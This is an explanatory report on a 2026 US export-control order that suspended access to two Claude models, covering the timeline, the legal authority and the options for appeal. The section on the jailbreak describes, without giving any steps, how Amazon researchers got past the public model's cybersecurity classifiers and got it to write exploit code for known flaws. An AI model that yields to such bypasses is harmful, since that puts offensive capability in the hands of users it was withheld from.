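# Due process and appeal for emergency restrictions on deployed AI systems

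## What happened when the US ordered two Claude models suspended?

A government imposes an emergency restriction on an AI system when it limits or ends access to a system people already use, before the developer or its customers can respond. Due process requires a government to treat people fairly when it takes something from them, usually by telling them why and letting them answer. An appeal is a request to review the decision. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, to keep foreign nationals from accessing two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

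### The launch and the warning

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for selected organizations to find and patch software flaws using the model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller automated systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. These safeguards were meant to keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose those abilities.

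Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The two then quarreled over who had access to Mythos. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House first threatened export controls around the beginning of June, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut that customer off without any such threat.

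Accounts differ on whether the government approved Fable 5's release. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that it did, after helping to test the model. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that Anthropic gave notice of the June 9 date several times and the government did not object. The difference matters because not objecting to a release is not the same as approving it. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a framework for pre-release review, but the framework was to be voluntary, and agencies had until August to build it.

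Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, promptly told the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on Thursday, June 11, during a White House call about something else, and officials there referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

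### Friday, June 12

By morning Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were discussing what to do. The two sides' accounts of the timing then differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern Time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details about it.

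Amodei joined three calls with roughly half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He defended the safeguards and argued that the bypass was specific and far less serious than a technique that would open up the whole model. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

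Lutnick's written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order allowed no grace period. According to reporting from that weekend, the 90-minute deadline had been given by telephone and had expired at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours earlier. Some later summaries, including one from the Atlantic Council, instead treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the written order.

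Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic would need a license before exporting either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited export control law and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Reuters, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that he gave as a reason the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He described this risk in general terms, without supporting facts. Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics in writing, and it had heard what it knew of the government's evidence orally.

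Lawyers call this kind of document an is-informed letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls on civilian goods with military uses, tell one company that it now needs a license, without publishing a rule. The department did not publish this letter either. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

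By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

### Why everyone lost access

Americans lost access to the models even though the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, never left Anthropic's servers. Users sent requests over the internet and the servers answered them, an arrangement known as API access, so Anthropic could end access worldwide in an evening and later restore it quickly. When a developer instead hands over the weights, whoever holds them can run a copy, and no later order will reliably get the copies back.

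The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, on the "deemed export" theory that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which it could not reliably check in real time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports the company's position that it could not screen out foreign persons on short notice. If the short notice was the obstacle, an order that took effect some weeks later might have affected only the foreign nationals it covered.

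The order affected four groups, though only Anthropic had received a letter. The company lost its two newest products after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The ban explicitly covered its foreign employees, which could have kept some of the researchers needed to fix the problem from working on the model, a risk Rozenshtein notes with controls on weights. Users abroad, including the cyber defenders of allied countries, lost tools they had begun to rely on. American customers lost them too, although the order did not target them. Legion, a US company that builds software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, said it had lost the tool at the center of its work "instantaneously" and called the harm "existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

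### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and was formerly its AI czar, gave the government's account on X on June 13. He said a trusted partner of both sides had broken through Fable 5's guardrails, giving a user the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the export control after he refused, Tom's Hardware reported. Other officials were harsher. One told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bessent told Amodei during one of Friday's calls that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

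Anthropic's answer distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get a specific forbidden behavior out of a model, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviors. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of attempts before launch, some by the US and British governments. It also said that the technique it had been shown found a small number of minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It expected every developer's safeguards to be vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and argued that no developer could release a new model if one such jailbreak justified a shutdown.

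On June 30 the company published more details, some of them less favorable to its case than its first statement. In one instance Fable 5 had not only identified a flaw but also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then ran the same task on eight other models, from its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. When a member of Congress asked Kessler in July whether BIS had done any analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI.

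There is little outside evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon research and called the order hasty and misguided in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the research, which Anthropic had given her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, but she said colleagues who backed it had not seen the research. The letter therefore shows what defenders wanted but is weak evidence of what Amazon had found.

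The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison covers what the bypass had produced so far, and it is persuasive on that point, because a demonstration that Haiku 4.5 can match is hardly a cyber weapon. Officials were concerned with what the model could do without the guardrail. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, even a small breach is alarming because the next one might expose more of the model's capabilities, and tests of weaker models on the same few flaws cannot rule this out. Officials claim that the technique did lead further, but the government has published nothing to show it.

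The dispute over whether Amodei "refused" is easier to resolve. People close to Anthropic say the company had no details in the first call and never declined to fix anything. Officials say its opening position was that there was no real issue. Both accounts can be true if Amodei thought officials had misunderstood the evidence and spent the 90 minutes he had to withdraw the product arguing with them.

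### From June 13 to July 1

Talks began immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible for any current model. By Thursday, a deal was reportedly being worked out. Legion sued on June 23. On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 but left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday, June 30.

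Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

Fable 5 became generally available again on July 1, not in mid-June behind nationality checks, as some trade reports say. Anthropic announced the date on June 30 and updated the post on July 1 to say that access "is now restored". Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported the same date for Reuters on June 30, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed the restoration on July 1. The order stood for 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for about a day longer.

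### Notice, hearing and review

Lawyers would analyze these events in terms of notice, hearings and their timing. Notice means telling the affected party what the government is about to do and why, in enough detail for the party to respond. A hearing is the chance to respond to someone with the power to decide otherwise, and an exchange of documents can be enough, without a courtroom. Notice and a hearing are called prior process if they come before the measure takes effect, and later process if they come only afterwards. An emergency is the standard justification for skipping prior process, on the understanding that later process will follow soon.

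Anthropic got limited notice, a partial hearing and some later process. The 1 p.m. call gave some notice, but a bare reference to national security left the company little to answer. The three calls with Amodei resembled a hearing because he put his case to people who could have changed their minds, but those same people were demanding the shutdown, and he was responding to evidence he had at most heard described. The weeks of meetings that followed served as later process, but they were a negotiation, with no published standard to meet and no deadline for a decision. Legion and the other customers had no notice or hearing at any stage.

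In judicial review, a court examines whether officials had the power they used and whether they used it properly. If it finds against them, it can set their act aside. A court can also issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, and can do so provisionally while the case is still running. Provisional injunctions matter most in a dispute like this one, because a full judgment would probably come long after the models had returned or the customers had moved on. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and to enjoin it, and the government lifted the order a week after Legion sued.

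Seven weeks after the shutdown, five senators asked the administration what notice an affected company gets, whether it may submit technical evidence, how long a decision takes, and how to seek reconsideration or appeal. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published their August 3 letter.

### The forms a restriction can take

Much of what a company can do about a restriction depends on its legal form. Lutnick's order was a license requirement, which made an activity unlawful without permission and invited the company to apply for it. A recall or withdrawal order takes a product off the market for everybody, so this was not a recall, although Anthropic called it one and users experienced it as one. Lutnick's letter left Anthropic free to serve any American it could identify. The company had to tell Americans and foreigners apart, and the government never had to defend a decision to cut Americans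 off.

Exclusion from government purchasing is narrower. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation kept Anthropic's models out of military work, including work by contractors, while ordinary customers continued to use them. A blocking order forbids third parties, such as app stores, network operators or business partners, from carrying a service or dealing with its supplier, so it suits cases where the supplier is abroad and beyond the government's reach.

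The government can also make an informal request, which has no legal force of its own. It made one in the 1 p.m. call on June 12, and when Anthropic did not comply, the license requirement followed within four and a half hours. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed without needing a letter, though it said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ...".

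## Did export control law authorize the order?

Lutnick had a good legal argument for controlling who could receive the weights of the two Claude models, but a much weaker one for controlling who could send the models questions, which was the restriction that cut off ordinary users. No court has ruled on either argument, and it is uncertain whether one could, so the best evidence is the text of the law and what BIS had told companies before June 2026.

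### How an is-informed letter works

Most export controls start from a published list. BIS gives sensitive products classification numbers, and an exporter checks its product, the destination and the buyer against the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to see whether it needs a license. BIS issues the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

Lutnick sent an is-informed letter, which bypasses the list. BIS bases these letters on who might end up with the goods or how the goods might be used. The requirement binds the company immediately, with no public comment period, and competitors can keep selling similar products unless they also receive letters. According to Rozenshtein, BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

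BIS can use a letter to require a license for an export, but it cannot use one to turn something into an export that the law does not treat as one. The method suits chips because sending a chip to Shanghai is plainly an export, so the only question is whether BIS should allow it. With Claude, the first question was whether the restricted activity was an export at all. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

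According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick gave two grounds for the order, a section of ECRA on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)) and a regulation on foreign military intelligence (15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b)).

### Emerging technology

Section 4817, which FindLaw reproduces in full, sets out two stages. Under subsection (a), the President must run a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must draw on public and classified information, consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States, and give the public notice and time to comment. Subsection (b)(1) then directs the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

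Congress expressly approved is-informed letters for emerging technology, which helps the government because Lutnick did not invent the method. But the letter belongs to the second stage, after a technology has been identified. On the natural reading, "interim" means the time between that identification and the publication of a regulation for the technology. The government has not publicly pointed to any identification of Fable 5, Mythos 5 or frontier models as a class. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so there is no earlier practice to go by.

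Four House members, two from each party, asked on June 18 whether the department had followed the interagency and notice process. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), places that process in § 4817(b)(2)(B), but it is in subsection (a). Subsection (b)(2)(B) separately requires the Secretary to consider countries, end uses and end users when deciding how strict a control should be, which is also relevant to a worldwide ban.

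Kessler defended the lack of interagency review by testifying that is-informed letters do not need formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, which review license applications (S&P Global, 2026). He is probably right about such letters in general, and § 744.22(b) mentions no agency but BIS. But his defense does not answer the objection under § 4817, because he was comparing the letter with a license decision, while the interagency work under § 4817 goes into identifying the technology before any letter is sent.

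The government could reply that agencies need not identify emerging technology model by model. ECRA does not define "emerging technology," as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* points out, and Congress asked for an ongoing process rather than a single rulemaking. When the Act was new, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* advised companies working on artificial intelligence to start preparing comments. If the agencies had identified advanced AI in general after taking comments, an interim letter about one developer's models might be enough, but the department would have to produce that identification.

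Section 4817 also has an exception that commentators have mostly overlooked. Subsection (b)(4) bars the Secretary from using this power on anything described in 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b), which shields "informational materials" from economic sanctions. Congress thereby wrote a limit from sanctions law into § 4817. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, treats the EAR as lacking that limit, which may be true of the EAR generally. Legion, the customer that sued, argues that the order restricts informational materials.

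### Foreign military intelligence

The second ground avoids the identification problem. Paragraph (b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows the bureau to require a license for "specific exports" of any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, even if the item is not on the control list. The bureau must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea.

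The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, but BIS can rely on the user alone. The regulation defines a military-intelligence use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of a military intelligence body, and finding flaws in ordinary software does not obviously fit. But Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, is on the regulation's list of users, and an unacceptable risk that it would get the item is enough, whatever it planned to do. Mayer Brown, though skeptical of the order as a whole, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record.

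The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend. The regulation refers to "diversion", so the government can argue that the listed countries are where an item might end up, even if the exporter first sends it elsewhere. A Russian officer can open an account in Germany, for example, so the regulation does not rule out a license requirement for exports to Germany. Still, BIS may cover only "specific exports", and it is hard to call all exports to everyone specific. BIS also reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale that might end with the GRU but not for a sale to a French hospital. Mayer Brown calls a license requirement that applies regardless of country or end use "without precedent".

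Neither legal ground makes up for the limits of the other. Section 4817 could support a control on all countries, but only for technology that the agencies had identified. BIS can use § 744.22(b) without that identification, but the regulation fits an order aimed at particular countries and the routes leading to them. Both cover only exports, reexports (onward shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country. If answering a prompt is none of these, neither ground supports the order's effect on ordinary users.

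### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of some other item, and the EAR's definition uses "required" instead of "necessary". Information therefore counts as technology because it helps people make or run something else. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify the items for which Claude was necessary. The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, well before models like Claude existed.

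The case for export control authority is strongest for model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export controls, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably releases technology. BIS had also treated weights as controllable before. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, created control list entry 4E091. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, except published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Even that rule did not cover models as such or their use.

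An order that covered only the weights would have had fairly strong legal support on this point. It would also have changed almost nothing for the public, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. The people affected would have been foreign employees who work with the weights directly.

### Does answering a prompt export the model?

Lutnick relied on both ordinary exports, which leave the United States, and deemed exports, which are releases of technology or source code to foreign nationals inside the country. When someone uses Fable 5 from Toronto, the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server, so nothing controlled crosses the border unless the answer is itself controlled. A foreign national's use of the model in Ohio is a deemed export only if there is a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does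 not reveal the technology.

BIS had given companies similar advice in three advisory opinions, which DeButts (2014) summarizes. In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the EAR, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. It added that the provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. Anthropic would have had to ask about nationality to keep serving Americans in June 2026.

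The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud provider whose foreign network administrators might see technology that customers had stored. In a passage quoted by Export Law Blog, BIS said the provider was not an "exporter" and so made no deemed export. The opinion helps Anthropic least, because Anthropic's foreign researchers work on the company's own technology, not on customers' material.

The last opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the service most like a chatbot. A company asked about online stores where customers run a program on the seller's server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software, even where the users were foreign governments and the program contained restricted encryption.

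These opinions are good evidence but do not settle the matter. BIS wrote each one in response to a single company's question, and it warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts might lead to different obligations. The provider in that case rented out machines on which customers ran their own programs, and it could not see what the customers were doing. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the program, which writes new material. BIS can also change its interpretation, but all three opinions were still on its website in June, and companies across the industry had relied on them for years. The department did not respond when Reuters asked about its authority.

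The government's main argument for treating access as release would probably be that access allows distillation, in which someone trains another model on huge numbers of a model's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way. Distillation does take something valuable, but the Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports.

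That comparison works for foreign nationals inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code to another country can still be an export of software. For users abroad, the simpler answer is that Anthropic sends them none of its own source or object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so concern about it supports limits on bulk use, or on particular laboratories, better than it supports cutting off a Canadian lawyer who asks one question.

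The exception for published software is a weaker defense. The EAR do not cover software that its owner has widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic. But Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 without distributing the software itself, and it had offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. The exception is more useful against the government's theory that letting people use Fable 5 releases it to them. Under that theory, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public by June 12, and the department would have to explain why that was not publication.

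Lutnick held to his theory when he relaxed the order on June 26. He wrote that safeguards were in place for trusted partners to "access" Mythos 5, so nobody needed a license to "export" it to them (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). He used the two words interchangeably, although whether they mean the same thing is in dispute.

### Are the answers themselves controlled?

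Rozenshtein suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks, the answer may itself be technology, and Anthropic has obviously sent it. The bureau allowed for this possibility in the 2014 opinion, which found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

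This is a serious argument for some answers. Working attack code might qualify, perhaps including the exploit that Fable 5 wrote during the jailbreak. But most answers would not. A contract summary, for example, is not necessary for the development of anything on the control list. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention outputs, and that an answer nobody has yet requested looks like the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release.

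Rozenshtein says that because only some answers are controlled, the government needs a preventive argument to justify banning all of them. It would have to argue that the filters were so unreliable that it could stop the dangerous answers only by stopping every answer. The public evidence does not show that the jailbreak was serious enough to support this argument. So although the outputs theory is stronger than the access theory, it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued.

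A different part of ECRA might have supported a control on access even without an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) explains that Congress also provided for controls on Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services. BIS had already noted in 2009 that rules on Americans' activities can cover a service even where the EAR do not. It was discussing help with missiles and with chemical or biological weapons, and said the provider must know that its service would directly assist with them. An order forbidding Anthropic to knowingly serve the GRU would have rested on much better authority. It would also have left nearly all users unaffected, but it would have done little to stop a GRU officer using a false name.

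### Congress and BIS since the order

On January 12, 2026, five months before the order, the House voted 369 to 22 to fill the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA as a separate category beside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's, if the Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*). This definition closely fits a foreigner using Claude, whether in Toronto or in Ohio.

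When the Senate sponsors introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act, they said that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Nearly two weeks after Lutnick's letter, FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, still described remote access as a "dangerous loophole" (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

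A pending bill is weak evidence of what an existing statute means, since legislators sometimes spell out what they think the law already provides. BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advocated for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. As of November 18 the bill had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

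BIS has acted on chips instead. Its interim rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect on November 19. That rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and removed entry 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule immediately on returning to office, and the Harvard essay dates the rescission to May 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced a rescission and stopped enforcing the rule, but left it in the regulations. On June 12, the regulations therefore still included an unenforced license requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, and Lutnick did not rely on it.

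The November rule requires a company to have a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS can extend the requirement by is-informed letter (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). BIS also says that its 2023 rules already prohibited supplying Chinese companies in this way, which will probably surprise many of those affected, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for all of the rule and considers it a significant exception to the 2009 opinion.

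The November rule does little to strengthen the case for the June order. BIS tied the new requirement to the chips, which are physical goods that somebody ships or transfers, and to customers from particular countries. The rule affects model access only indirectly. According to WilmerHale, a chip supplier may have to look into whether a data center's permitted customers are training or providing AI models for a Chinese company. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that BIS could publish technical thresholds for models of concern in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, but the November rule set a threshold only for computing power.

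## What can a company ask of the Commerce Department itself?

Anthropic recovered its models by talking to officials almost daily for 18 days. Under the EAR, a company can also take more formal routes, such as applying for a license, appealing to the head of BIS, or asking BIS what its rules mean. It is unclear whether Anthropic tried any of these, and BIS keeps information about license applications confidential.

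### Applying for a license

A license permits exports of particular items, for particular uses, to the parties named in the application. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for one. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* says that Anthropic was to apply through SNAP-R, the bureau's online system, and mention the letter. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the applicant for an export from the United States must normally be the exporter, meaning the American party that controls what leaves the country. As a customer, Legion probably could not have applied for itself.

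Applying for a license fits an is-informed letter in principle, because the letter requires one, but it works poorly for a public chatbot. Anthropic could have listed its Glasswing partners or its foreign researchers in an application, but it could hardly have listed the hundreds of millions of people to whom it said it had deployed the model. While the order was in force, the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. That information might eventually have supported a broader application or a service for Americans only.

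Any application would have started at a disadvantage because the military-intelligence rule carries a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires applicants under that rule to supply everything they know about the military-intelligence uses or users involved. Anthropic would have had to rebut a risk that Lutnick had described only in general terms.

BIS's *Part 750* gives the government 90 calendar days to decide an application or refer it to the President. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, and a department that makes no recommendation within 30 days counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can move up through three interagency stages. The time allowed for the whole sequence comes to exactly 90 days:

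| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the departments | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may escalate | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may escalate | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
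| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The actual wait can be longer. The time limits exclude, for example, the time an applicant takes to answer questions and the time officials spend checking a recipient abroad. On its page about the Operating Committee, BIS describes the 14 days for the chair's decision as an average. An applicant can request emergency processing, but BIS alone judges whether the circumstances justify it.

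This route gives officials outside Commerce a larger role than any other formal route. The two upper bodies decide by majority vote, so other departments could in principle overrule Commerce. But only departments can escalate a case; the applicant may present information in person to the Operating Committee but can't take the case further. The Commerce Secretary also chairs the Review Board, so Lutnick would have presided over the last vote before the case could reach the President. Some reviewers from outside Commerce would not have been neutral either. As Rozenshtein notes, the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic over the supply-chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the export order.

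If BIS intends to deny an application, it must send the applicant a written notice within five days of that decision. The notice must give the legal basis, the specific considerations as far as national security allows, and any changes that would make BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final unless BIS announces a different decision by the 45th day. Anthropic received no such explanation on June 12. Three days later, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) still urged the department to publish the steps that would remove the threat. A company that applies to sell something new can therefore learn more about the government's objections than one whose existing product BIS stops by letter.

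### Appealing to the Under Secretary

As of August 2026, BIS's *Part 756* allows "any person directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The appeal must arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice. For a letter dated June 12, the deadline would have been July 27.

The rule excludes several kinds of decision from appeal, including regulations, most penalties and refusals to remove a party from the Entity List. It does not list is-informed letters among the exclusions, so it appears to allow appeals against them. BIS can impose the same military-intelligence license requirement by letter or by amending its regulations, but on this reading a company could appeal only against the letter.

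Customers may qualify too. The government could argue that the order affected them only indirectly, through Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone. That argument would be stronger against a purely American customer than against Legion, whose Canadian developers were foreign persons under the order. Customers would also have needed to know what the letter said, but it was unpublished until Bloomberg printed it on June 16.

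An appellant submits a full written statement and may request an informal hearing, which the Under Secretary can refuse. At a hearing, the company can use only its own submissions and whatever material the department chooses to release, so Anthropic might never have seen the government's evidence about the jailbreak. The Under Secretary has no fixed deadline but must decide "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The order remains in force during the appeal unless he grants a stay.

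Jeffrey Kessler was the Under Secretary in June. He told the House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global reported. He would have been reviewing a judgment he publicly defended. He could have delegated the decision, but only to his deputy or another BIS official. A Commerce employee from outside the bureau may run the hearing but can only recommend an outcome.

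Lutnick's signature on the June 12 letter made this problem worse, because an appeal would have gone to one of his subordinates. Some other is-informed letters come from the End-User Review Committee, an interagency body that also controls the Entity List. A Deputy Assistant Secretary signs those letters, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, so an appeal goes to a more senior official who may have had no part in the decision.

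An appeal was probably available, though this is an inference from the text. Part 756 covers actions "taken by BIS", and the military-intelligence rule gives its power to BIS. According to HEAL Security, the letter was also to last until BIS itself revised or rescinded it. The government might still have argued that no appeal was available, because § 4817 gives its power to the Secretary.

Part 756 does not forbid the Under Secretary from reversing an order the Secretary has signed, and it makes the Under Secretary's decision final. But Kessler seems very unlikely to reverse Lutnick without Lutnick's agreement. More realistically, an appeal could have produced written reasons or a narrower order that exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. It might also have let the Secretary back down without embarrassment. An appeal would do little for a company that needs its product back this month.

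### Asking what the rules mean

A company can ask BIS to classify a product by stating where it falls on the control list, if anywhere. Under Part 750, BIS is supposed to answer within 14 days. In May 2026, Part 748 also included a procedure for developers to confirm that an AI model fell outside entry 4E091, the control on advanced model weights, which BIS was not enforcing.

A classification would not have helped Anthropic, because the requirement in Lutnick's letter did not depend on the control list, as the Harvard Law Review essay explains. A classification also does not settle whether an item is subject to the EAR, which was one of the main legal questions.

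A more relevant option is to request an advisory opinion on how BIS interprets a rule, or on whether a particular transaction needs a license and is likely to get one. The bureau must answer within 30 days. Anthropic could have asked whether BIS still held, as it did in its 2014 opinion, that letting customers run a program on the seller's server does not export the software. But the same bureau that had issued the letter would have answered, and a favorable reply about licensing would not have bound it to grant a license.

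These requests are more useful to companies that have not received a letter. Another developer could have asked in June whether it needed a license to serve foreign users, but asking would have risked prompting a letter of its own.

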